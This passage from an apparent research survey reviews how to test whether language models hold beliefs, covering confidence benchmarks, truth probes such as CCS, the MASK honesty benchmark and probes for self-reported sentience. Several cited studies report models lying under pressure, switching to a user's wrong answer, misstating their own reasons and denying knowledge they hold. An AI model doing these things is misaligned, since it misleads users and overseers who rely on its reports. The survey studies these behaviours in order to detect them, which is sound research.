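Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Their tests, called CoherenceBench in the conference version, check whether a model's confidence obeys the rules of probability. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: by asking the model for the probability that its answer was correct, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the words "True" and "False" when asked to check the answer, and by asking each question 16 times and counting how often the answers agreed.

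One rule is that the probabilities of competing answers should add up to 1. When the main model, a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, stated its confidence in each answer, the total was off by 5.1 on average, so it was typically about 6. This suggests that the model was nearly certain of whichever answer it had just given.

Another rule concerns questions with two steps, such as "What is the official language of the country where Paramaribo is?" Asking "What is the official language of Suriname?" removes the first step, so the model should be at least as confident in its answer. When confidence was measured by counting repeated answers, the model was more confident about the two-step version of 31% of questions. Its stated confidence broke the rule on only 4.9%, but Matta and colleagues point out that this is mostly because nearly all the stated figures were close to 1.

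The 31% probably overstates how incoherent the model's beliefs were. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Paramaribo is in Brazil. It will confidently answer "Portuguese" to the two-step question, but may be less sure what people speak in Suriname. The test counts this as a violation, although the model's beliefs are consistent and only one of them is false. The rule applies to the model's answers only if it gets the first step right, so a tester should ask about that step separately and keep only the two-step questions whose first step the model answers correctly.

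Chance could also produce some violations. If a model has a 70% chance of giving its usual answer to each version, the harder version will get the higher count out of 16 in about 42% of comparisons. Larger samples or a minimum gap would reduce this problem.

Counting answers also measures credence only if how often a model gives an answer matches how strongly it believes it, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge. A sensible person who thought "Dutch" was 60% likely to be right would say it every time, not six times in ten. The count also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly tokens are drawn, so the tester can change the measured confidence without changing the model. For one-word answers with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the temperature of 0.5 used in these tests changes the shares to about 84% and 16%.

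The results on paraphrases are harder to explain away. Nine other models were asked about the same fact in several wordings, and their confidence was measured by counting repeated answers. The average gap between a model's highest and lowest confidence ranged from 0.25 to 0.68. Telling one small Llama model to think step by step reduced its errors on two-step questions but barely changed this gap, which went from 0.50 to 0.49. A tester who used only one wording could therefore be misled about how settled these models' answers were.

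Asking a model the same question repeatedly can change its answers. *From Drift to Coherence* had models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in sequence and found that the probabilities they assigned to the answers drifted early on. A rational agent's credence shouldn't be expected to move in either direction without new evidence. It is therefore better to ask each question in a fresh conversation, unless the tester wants to measure the drift.

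In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) instead used multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. They compared a model's position before and after adding to the text it was working from. On an ordinary question, a model may change its answer because it has worked out the right one, which makes consistency hard to separate from ability. The model has no such reason to change its answer when every option is correct.

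Larger models weren't consistently better on this test. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also increased the number of logical failures. The questions don't need an answer key, but the answers can't show that a model takes one option to be true and the others false. Someone who picks 13 when asked for a prime number between 10 and 20 doesn't think that 11 is wrong. The test measures whether a model sticks to a choice and reasons from it, which is related to belief.

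### Stated reasons and actual decisions

A model may report how likely an event is fairly well but report its own reasons badly. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, policies or software systems and name the feature that mattered most. Each option had four features rated low, medium or high, which for a drug were efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. Neither option was better on every feature, so the model had to make a trade-off.

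The researchers fitted an equation to each model's earlier choices:

logit Pr(choose A) = *β*₀ + Σ *β*_f · *d*_f

Here *d*_f is how much better option A is than option B on feature *f*, and *β*_f is the weight the model appears to give that feature. The equation predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. But the model named the feature that contributed most to the predicted choice only 61.0% of the time.

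Some of this disagreement is unimportant, because two features often mattered almost equally. In an analysis based on the model's actual choice, the named feature differed from the inferred one in 42% of cases in the quarter where the top two features were closest, and in 11% of cases in the quarter where one feature led most clearly. To check the rest, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases of disagreement and removed one feature at a time. Removing the feature the equation identified changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the feature the model had named changed it in 36%. The equation was therefore a better guide to what the choice depended on than the model's own account.

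These studies mostly measured something different from Smolin and Wilder's. Freedman and Toni asked models to explain their own decisions, whereas Smolin and Wilder asked them about patients, games and experiments. A person can judge well which drug is safer and still be wrong about why they chose it. Matta and colleagues asked the model whether the answer it had just given was right, which is also closer to a question about the model itself. They told it to reply with only a number, while Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning first.

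Smolin and Wilder also used a looser standard, mainly testing whether answers rise and fall together, while Matta and colleagues tested whether the numbers follow exact rules. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high will rank people correctly by weight, but its readings for two people separately won't add up to its reading for both together. The disagreement is smaller still because Matta and colleagues tested mostly small or medium-sized models, and Smolin and Wilder also found substantial inconsistency in weaker ones. Strong models seem to have fairly coherent degrees of belief about the cases in these tests, but weaker models, and questions about a model's own reasoning, need to be checked separately.

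### When a recalled rule passes the test

Consistent answers can also come from knowing the rule a test is based on. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, although both parts could be true. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it and then denies having that belief.

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in October 2026 on sentences that state something and then deny believing it, made from 200 everyday propositions. In one, a speaker called Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," and the model judges whether this makes sense. Like people, the models overall judged such sentences less acceptable than ordinary ones ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay") and more acceptable than contradictions ("The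 side gate is closed, but it isn't").

The judgements also passed two checks against memorisation. Rewording the sentence generally didn't make the models accept it more often. In the other check, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and then adds "but I don't believe that", which is reasonable. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they didn't. It rose much less, or hardly at all, for sentences that the worksheet shouldn't affect.

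To check whether the models were working out what Robin believed, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that she could be in and asked each model what she would probably say in each. They separately asked which situations she could be in if she said the odd sentence. The two sets of answers should match, but for most models they didn't. For example, suppose engineers have shown that a glass walkway is safe, but Robin still believes it isn't. Many models judged that she wouldn't say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" in this situation, but when told that she had said it, they gave this situation as a likely explanation. Reasoning before answering made such mismatches more common.

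The models' written reasoning suggests a simpler explanation, that they were recalling a known rule about the paradox. Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning, and models often applied or reinterpreted such a rule. Zheng and colleagues note that written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how a model reaches its answer. People might also give mismatched answers in the two roles. Still, the models' training data probably included a good deal about this paradox, and recalling a rule would explain both the good judgements and the mismatches.

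A set of reworded questions can therefore rule out memorised wording without ruling out a memorised principle. Using plain propositions doesn't rule out a memorised principle either, because no model in the study had a gate to look at and the test was about Robin's beliefs. It helps to ask for the same information in two directions, as Zheng and colleagues did. To study a model's own beliefs, a tester could give it a floor plan with one gate marked closed and ask for a route through the grounds. In another conversation, the tester could give it the same plan with a route that avoids the gate, and ask why someone might have chosen that route.

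### Whether the belief belongs to the model, a conversation or a character

Pooling answers from separate conversations assumes that the answers express the same belief. That assumption would be wrong if each conversation creates a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it may. In a blog post, Wilder asks whether a belief belongs to the base model, the model given a particular set of instructions, or the model given a whole conversation.

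*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) gave an early argument against the first option. Jacob Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe one list of claims, some believe another, and some believe everything on both lists, including the contradictions. He trained a small language model on 10,000 of its articles without author labels. The model learned to continue each article consistently with its author's beliefs, and a simple classifier could identify the kind of author from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. Across articles, however, the model's output contradicted itself as much as the encyclopedia did. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect a model trained on text by authors with incompatible beliefs to have its own belief about any claim, because only the simulated authors have beliefs.

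That conclusion is convincing for the encyclopedia, where the authors disagree by design and nothing favours one over another. It is less convincing for a current assistant, because almost everyone who writes about Paris agrees that it is in France, and post-training strongly favours one character. Plain questions also can't show a tester who holds the belief, because the model, the assistant and nearly every other character would give the same answer. The tester needs a claim on which the characters differ, such as the existence of the aether, which a model playing Darwin should accept.

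Even then, the character may be stating the claim without believing it. Sturgeon and colleagues follow a false claim with a question whose answer depends on whether the model believes the claim. Another model then classifies the reply as fitting the claim, contradicting it, hedging or incoherent. For example, after "Darwin" has affirmed the aether, a tester could ask what would happen to a beam of light in a container with no aether in it. A reply that fits the claim shows that the character's views are consistent, though a good actor would also answer consistently.

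Smolin and Wilder assigned no characters and measured how much belief varies between conversations. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. From each piece of reasoning, they started five new conversations and asked for a probability. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If the belief belonged entirely to the weights, the 25 answers about a case should vary in the same way whichever reasoning they followed.

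They then asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, but answers that followed different reasoning about the same case still helped predict each other. The belief therefore seems to belong partly to the model and partly to the running conversation, which Smolin and Wilder call an instance. We would expect much the same of two doctors with the same training who had thought about a patient separately. But the result comes from uncertain cases and only two models, neither among the strongest. Answers to plain questions should differ less.

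Even within a single conversation, a model may not keep a stable position unless it has written it down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) tests this with a guessing game in which one model is told to secretly pick one of ten numbers or things, and another asks it yes-or-no questions. The first model doesn't write down its choice, so its answers can be consistent with each other without depending on any particular choice until only one option remains. Testers who want to know what a model believed midway through a task should therefore ask it at that point, in a copy of the conversation, rather than at the end.

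### Asking without pressure before testing honesty

The MASK benchmark relies heavily on the assumption that a belief stays the same between conversations. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure lying separately from error. They define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when under no pressure to deceive, provided this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions.

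Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing publicity for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. The researchers also ask about the same claim three times in separate, neutral prompts. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. Another language model then records which answer, if any, each reply gives.

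The benchmark counts a lie when the neutral answers agree with each other but the statement under pressure contradicts them. If the neutral answers disagree or the model says it doesn't know, the benchmark records "no belief" instead of a lie. A separate accuracy score compares the neutral answer with the truth, so a model that wrongly believes the rate was 4% and says so under pressure is inaccurate but honest.

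The repeated questions filter out most random guesses, but not a fixed habit. A model trained to give a reassuring reply about some subject could repeat it in all five answers, and MASK would record that reply as the model's belief. Neutral wording removes the pressure the tester added, but not pressures from the model's training.

One group of examples in MASK has no neutral questions. According to the summary of the benchmark in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), these examples give the model the relevant facts privately in its instructions and then encourage it to mislead the user. MASK counts these facts as the model's beliefs because they are in the input. That is a natural use of observational questions, but it would be safer to check by asking the model about the same facts without encouraging it to mislead, since a model can overlook a line in long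 instructions or treat it as part of a story.

The comparison also assumes that the pressure changes only what the model says. Ren and colleagues try to ensure this by avoiding prompts that claim new evidence and settings that are obviously fictional. But a detailed role could still change what the model believes in that conversation, as Smith and colleagues think happened when they told Gemini that it was Qwen. The model would then be saying what it currently believes, but MASK would score its answer as a lie.

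To check the benchmark's verdicts, Ren and colleagues continued the pressured conversations with GPT-4o, removed the pressure and asked whether its earlier statement had been honest. Its replies agreed with the verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or told the truth. This supports the verdicts, but a model that knows the poverty rate could recognise the earlier statement as false by rereading it, whatever it had believed at the time. Asking for a practical decision before removing the pressure would be more informative. For example, after a model has told the public that poverty is below 5%, a tester could ask it, still in the same role, how many households a confidential relief budget should cover.

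## What probes trained on true and false statements have found

Consistent answers don't show what internal state, if any, produces them. Researchers can look for that state in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can use Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions as criteria: accuracy on plain questions, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use in producing the model's output.

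### Searching for truth without an answer key

An influential early method tried to find such a state without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to know what a model knows even where people can't check it, so they relied on logic instead of an answer key. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works like this for a question such as "Are cats mammals?":

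1. Write the question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for each version.
2. Subtract the average activations for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. Otherwise the probe could simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe to turn each version's activations into a probability that its answer is right, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average, across all the questions:

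loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always returning 0.5, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Reading the answer off the model's output probabilities gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were robust to this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS scored 83.8% on the same prompts, so UnifiedQA's activations contained right answers that its output didn't give.

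But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can get an equally low loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions instead of truth. For example, suppose a probe returns *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every question containing the letter "z", and the reverse for every other question. The two numbers always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible. A probe that marks every wrong answer as right also has the same loss as one that makes no mistakes. Burns and colleagues chose between these two readings by checking which was more accurate, which requires an answer key.

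The proof doesn't show that training would find the letter "z", because the activations may contain no direction that corresponds to it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. In one, they added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random to each film review, then trained probes on the answers "positive" and "negative". Exactly one answer agrees with Alice, so agreement with Alice is just as consistent as truth. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and did poorly at predicting whether the reviews were positive or negative.

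The prompt may have invited this mistake, since it also tells the model that Alice is an expert whose answers everyone copies, and a model that predicts text should then expect the next speaker to copy her. That doesn't explain why the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50% when Farquhar and colleagues first ran the random-word test, which Laurito and colleagues later adapted. In a subtler version, Alice's views stayed the same in every prompt. A talk with the same title, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, describes her as an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. Almost half of the CCS probes learned her answers about companies, and they differed from the others only in their random starting values.

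In all these cases the search found whatever stood out most in the activations. Plots showed that the model still represented whether the review was positive, but less prominently than Alice's opinion or the random word. The consistency rule also seems to have mattered little even when CCS worked. Farquhar and colleagues cite an estimate that taking the direction along which the paired activations differ most is 97–98% as effective as CCS.

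*3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* suggests using unlabelled hard questions to find several candidate probes, then using easy labelled questions to pick the truthful one. This only helps if the truthful probe and the others give different answers to the easy questions. For example, if Alice is right about everything easy, the labels can't distinguish a probe that tracks her opinion from one that tracks the truth.

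### Accuracy and coherence

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions with labelled data. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer reads and updates) and on single attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones). The large models did well on accuracy, and pushing the activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which bears on the use condition. Coherence was moderate. Uniformity depended on the training data, since training probes on diverse statements produced directions that worked across subjects.

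The results were most encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as a minimal form of functionalism. But *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that linear probes could also detect sycophancy, most clearly in a few heads in the middle layers. A head that separates true statements from false ones on plain questions therefore still needs testing on questions where the user is wrong.

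Coherence also concerns how beliefs stand up alongside each other. A model might give "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally high probabilities while also finding it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tried to measure this difference. They adapted a proposal by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, on which a stable belief stays probable given anything else that the believer doesn't reject. Their measure of the stability of a belief *P* is

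*γ*(*P*) = share of the other statements *x* that the model doesn't disbelieve for which Pr(*P* given *x*) > *t*

where *t* is the threshold for belief. With invented figures and a threshold of 0.45, the calculation for the two beliefs looks like this:

| Statement *x* that the model doesn't disbelieve | Pr(Paris is in France, given *x*) | Pr(Oslo is in Norway, given *x*) |
|---|---|---|
| Surat is in India | 0.97 | 0.93 |
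| Lima is in Peru | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates (both invented) | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Stability | 4/4 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Dies and colleagues applied this to 12 assistant models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. They first used a probe to sort the statements into "true" (belief), "false" (disbelief) and "neither" (suspended judgement). They set the threshold at the lowest probability of "true" among the statements classed as beliefs. To estimate the conditional probabilities, they had each model process sentences of the form "Given *x*, *P*" and trained another probe to classify these sentences.

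Average stability had a median across models of 0.88 for statements about cities, 0.71 for those about drugs and 0.74 for those about word meanings. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The probabilities were almost never exactly coherent, but making them coherent typically meant adjusting each by only 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for word meanings. These results also make statements about cities a sensible place to start.

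It is less clear that the measure captures relations between beliefs. In the probe's training data, the label for "Given *x*, *P*" depended only on whether *x* and *P* were true, false or neither, not on what they were about. If *x* was false, the label was "neither". Otherwise, it was the same as for *P* alone. A probe that learned these labels perfectly would therefore give practically every true belief in a set the same stability. The differences between true beliefs must have another source, perhaps how easily an irrelevant clause disturbs the reading of *P*. Irrelevant clauses also largely determine the score. Among 1,000 statements that a model doesn't disbelieve, a single rival claim about Oslo changes the stability of "Oslo is in Norway" by only 0.001.

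Dies and colleagues also found that the same beliefs tended to be unusually fragile in different models, but they acknowledge that features of the statements or the measurement could explain this. Another way of estimating the conditional probabilities ranked the beliefs similarly but pushed most scores towards 1. A score such as 0.88 therefore means little except in comparison with other scores from the same method.

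A separate test of behaviour gives the measure some support. Dies and colleagues paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, had a simulated user dispute the answer three times, and averaged the size of the change in the original answer's probability after each dispute. If that probability went from 0.95 to 0.90, 0.70 and then 0.75, the average change would be 0.10. The probability changed more for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

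The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for drugs and 0.022 for word meanings. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations, entirely below zero in one, and included zero in the other 24. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the consistent direction, though the 36 results aren't independent, because the models share statements and often a developer. Stability also isn't good in itself, since a model that kept giving the same false answer whatever the evidence would score very well.

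### Uniformity across kinds of truth

Probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones, which Herrmann and Levinstein took as weak evidence against uniformity, at least for simple linear probes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of material. Their dataset, FLEED, covers fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional truths.

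| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Giving a jury correct information is not wrong | Giving a jury correct information is wrong |

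Each kind has about 1,200 statements, except the ethical kind, which has 4,000. For all but the ethical statements, the model's input was a dialogue in which a user asks for a fact and an assistant replies with the statement. In the main model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

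The transfer to fiction makes it a little harder to call this belief. Someone who knows the story believes that Peter Pan can fly *in the story*, not that a real boy can fly. A probe that classifies both "Peter Pan can fly" and "Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes" as true may be detecting whether a statement is a correct reply to the user's request, rather than whether the model represents it as true of the world.

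Ying and colleagues then tried two harder sets. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They asked again after a user with impressive credentials stated an answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. They compared these with cases where the user stated the model's original answer. The model's final reply agreed with the user in both groups, so agreement alone couldn't distinguish them.

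In a setup called expectation-inverted lying, the model was given Azaria and Mitchell's statements and told to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements broke this instruction, so they were labelled lies, and false statements were labelled honest.

Probes trained on FLEED almost completely failed on both sets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The labels are reversed on the inverted set, so a probe that tracked truth should have an AUROC near 0 there, and one that tracked whether the reply followed the user's instruction should have an AUROC near 1. The observed value fits neither, so the instruction seems to disrupt whatever the probe detects.

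Part of the probe's failure on the sycophancy test could come from the format. In FLEED, the assistant states a complete claim, but in the sycophancy test it names an option such as "(D)", and whether that is correct depends on a question earlier in the text. To check, a tester could use the same multiple-choice questions without any opinion from the user and see whether the probe separates right answers from honest mistakes.

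Format can't fully explain this, though. Probes trained on the non-ethical FLEED statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 in the post-trained version of the larger model and 0.59 in that of the smaller. Post-training apparently moved the representation of sycophantic replies away from that of other falsehoods. This complicates testing chatbots, because post-training also produces much of the agreeableness that testers want to separate from belief.

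When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, it did well on all of them. They infer that a general truth direction exists and that narrower training fails to find it. But a single probe can do well by adding up several separate signals. Suppose a model has one scale for factual statements and another for honest and sycophantic replies. True statements are at +1 and false ones at −1 on the factual scale, and both are at 0 on the other. Honest replies are at +1 and sycophantic ones at −1 on the second scale, and both are at 0 on the factual scale. A probe trained on facts uses only the factual scale, so it gives every reply in the sycophancy set the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. A probe trained on both sets can add the two scales and classify every example correctly, although this model has no general representation of truth.

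Further experiments suggest that both narrow and shared signals exist. After Ying and colleagues removed the shared directions from the activations, they still found others that worked well on one kind of statement and hardly better than chance on the rest. They conclude that models have a spectrum of truth directions, from general to highly specific.

They also found a better way to compare probes. The usual cosine similarity between probe directions was near zero for most pairs of subjects, even when probes transferred almost perfectly between them. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the usual one. The near-zero cosine that Sturgeon and colleagues reported between their probes for truth and for past opinion is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated, though the difference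 in average scores is still evidence for that. The weighted version can't predict whether a probe will work on unsettled questions, because it requires a second probe trained on labelled examples of those questions.

### What a training set should include

A user who asks for a fact expects a true one, so truth and the user's expectations almost always coincide in FLEED. The training data give a probe no reason to track one rather than the other. To separate them, a tester can vary what the user says and what the model replies independently:

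| User's stated view | Model's reply | True? | Agrees with the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riga is in Latvia | Riga is in Latvia | Yes | Yes |
| Riga is in Latvia | Riga is in Estonia | No | No |
| Riga is in Estonia | Riga is in Estonia | No | Yes |
| Riga is in Estonia | Riga is in Latvia | Yes | No |

A probe that tracks only agreement scores 50% on these four rows. The tester can then repeat them with an instruction to lie. In a study of belief, each claim should keep its original label under that instruction, because a model that believes Riga is in Latvia should still believe it when told to say otherwise. Ying and colleagues' reversed labels suit a lie detector. But a probe trained on them has to score the same true sentence differently under different instructions, so it can't measure only whether the model takes the sentence to be true.

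No list of such variations will be complete. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data available but warn that the probe may still miss a new kind of deception. The tester should therefore keep at least one whole kind of pressure, such as threats or flattery, out of the training data and use it only for testing.

### Information a model contains and information it uses

*Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a direction a probe can read may have no causal connection to the model's output. Researchers usually check for a connection by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

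Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as it processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with directions specific to one subject increased the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, and steering with the general direction reduced it by 0.07. These changes would turn a ratio of 4 into about 4.2 and 3.7, respectively.

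The general direction was therefore good for reading but slightly harmful for steering. This is consistent with the probe adding up separate signals, only some of which the model uses. The test also put the general direction at somewhat of a disadvantage, because all the questions were factual and the direction mixed in information about sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm.

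Even the successful steering doesn't look much like changing a belief. Its effect was largest, though still slight, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, and it had almost no effect where the model favoured the wrong one. It lowered the probability of the wrong answer and left the probability of the right one unchanged.

Mendozza and Søgaard's finding that steering reliably changes behaviour is more favourable. But a large enough change to the activations will alter almost any model's output, so it matters how the output changes. For the claim that water expands when it freezes, a tester could steer the model towards "false" and then ask how much space to leave in a sealed water tank on an unheated boat. If the answer is now to fill the tank to the top, and the model's advice about the boat's batteries is still sensible, the tester has evidence that a true-or-false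 question can't give that the model uses what the probe found.

### From settled questions to a model's own sentience

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and used classifiers to check whether the answers were sincere. They also asked the models the same questions about humans and about language models in general.

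The training questions had the same form but known answers. For example, humans can get bruises, and language models can't secrete digital pheromones. Kaiser and Enderby removed questions that the model didn't answer correctly and repeated the rest with an instruction to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No", so that a classifier couldn't succeed by predicting the model's next word. They also added questions about dangerous knowledge, such as how to assemble firearms, which models probably have but may have learned to deny having.

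The main model, Qwen3-32b, gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.97 for sentience questions about humans and 0.12 for those about itself. The most reliable classifier, a simple logistic regression, gave 0.98 for humans and 0.07 for the model. Training the classifier on statements from Marks and Tegmark and from Bürger and colleagues, rewritten as questions, hardly changed the result. When Kaiser and Enderby told the model to always say "Yes", it did, but the classifier's average for the model's sentience stayed below 0.25.

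By contrast, a classifier based on the difference between average activations mostly followed the model's output. Its average rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 under the same instruction. Kaiser and Enderby prefer the logistic regression because it also did better on questions they had held back from training. That is a reasonable criterion, but it assumes that the classifier that does best on questions about bruises will also do best on questions about sentience.

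The forced answers show that the logistic regression doesn't just detect the next word, but they can't show whether it detects the model's belief or the answer the model would normally give, because the filter ensured that belief and normal answer matched on the ordinary training questions. If a model had learned to deny sentience regardless of what it represented internally, a classifier that recovered the model's normal answer would still return "No".

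Only the questions about dangerous knowledge can separate a belief from a normal but insincere answer. Kaiser and Enderby tested the classifiers on 100 new questions of this kind, about hacking, fraud and manipulation. In the strictest version, they kept only questions where the model said language models in general have the knowledge but denied having it itself. The logistic regression still indicated "Yes", which is the best evidence in the study that it can detect knowledge the model denies having. The other two classifiers failed this test.

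Even here, the classifier may have learned to associate the wording of a question with the answer "Yes". The dangerous-knowledge questions in both the training and the test data ask whether "you have knowledge about how" to do something, and the answer is always yes unless the question is negated. Adding questions with the same wording but the answer "No", such as whether the model knows how to open the safe at an invented bank, would help rule out this shortcut.

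Kaiser and Enderby suggest that their method satisfies Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition, partly because the classifier's output stays stable when the model is told to deceive. But this shows that the model's answer can change while the representation stays the same, which, if anything, suggests that the model isn't using the representation to answer. To show use, they would need to alter the representation and see how the model's output changed.

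Some of the questions were also ambiguous. When questions about hearing, touch, smell and taste used the word "you", GPT-OSS-20b gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.56, and the classifier gave 0.63. The model's written reasoning suggests that it often took "you" to mean the user. When the questions were about language models in general, the figures were 0.04 and 0.08. A tester who saw only the results for "you" might have concluded that the model believed it had these senses.

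The results make it only slightly less likely that these models are hiding a belief in their own sentience. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on plain facts fail on statements where post-training has shaped what the model says under social pressure. A chatbot's remarks about its own experiences resemble those statements more than they resemble its remarks about bruises.

A tester would need settled questions that resemble an unsettled one in the ways that matter to justify using a probe on the unsettled one. For sentience, these would be questions about the model itself, with known answers that its training discourages it from giving. "Yes" and "No" would each have to be correct equally often. The probe would have to work on these questions without having been trained on anything similar. Researchers could base some of the questions on facts they have planted in a model, since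 they know what they tried to teach it.

The probe should also be able to return "neither", and should do so for statements about the number of stars in the Milky Way. On the unsettled question, its readings should stay consistent when the statement is negated or reworded, and should agree with those of other probes that passed the same tests. If the probes disagree, as Kaiser and Enderby's did, the tester needs evidence from similar questions for trusting one probe over the others.

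The use condition is the hardest to meet. A tester who alters a model's representation of whether water expands has a fairly clear idea of which advice should change, but a much less clear idea of what a model that believed itself sentient should do differently, apart from saying so.

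## Tests in environments whose state is known

A tester who builds a model's environment knows the right answer to every question about it. Artificial environments also make it easier to test whether a model uses what it represents. For example, if a model is trying to cross a grid and believes there is a wall on its left, it shouldn't move left.

### Board games and short scenes

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million lists of random legal moves in the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and flip any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of their own. The model, Othello-GPT, was never shown a board or the rules and was trained only to continue lists of moves, yet its top choice was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this accuracy, because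 another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The model couldn't have copied this from its input, which gives the square of each move but not the discs it flipped. Linear probes misread more than 20% of the squares, but probes with one extra layer misread only 1.7% at the model layer where they were most accurate.

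To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. They compared the model's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board, and counted each missing legal move and each included illegal move as an error. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors with the edits, compared with 2.68 without them. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

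In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to label discs as black or white. The model represents discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of whoever moves next. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so no single direction corresponds to "black". When linear probes were trained on "mine" and "yours" instead, their accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99%. Simply adding the right direction to the activations also changed the model's moves as effectively as the earlier method had. A tester whose probe fails should therefore consider whether the model represents the same facts in different terms.

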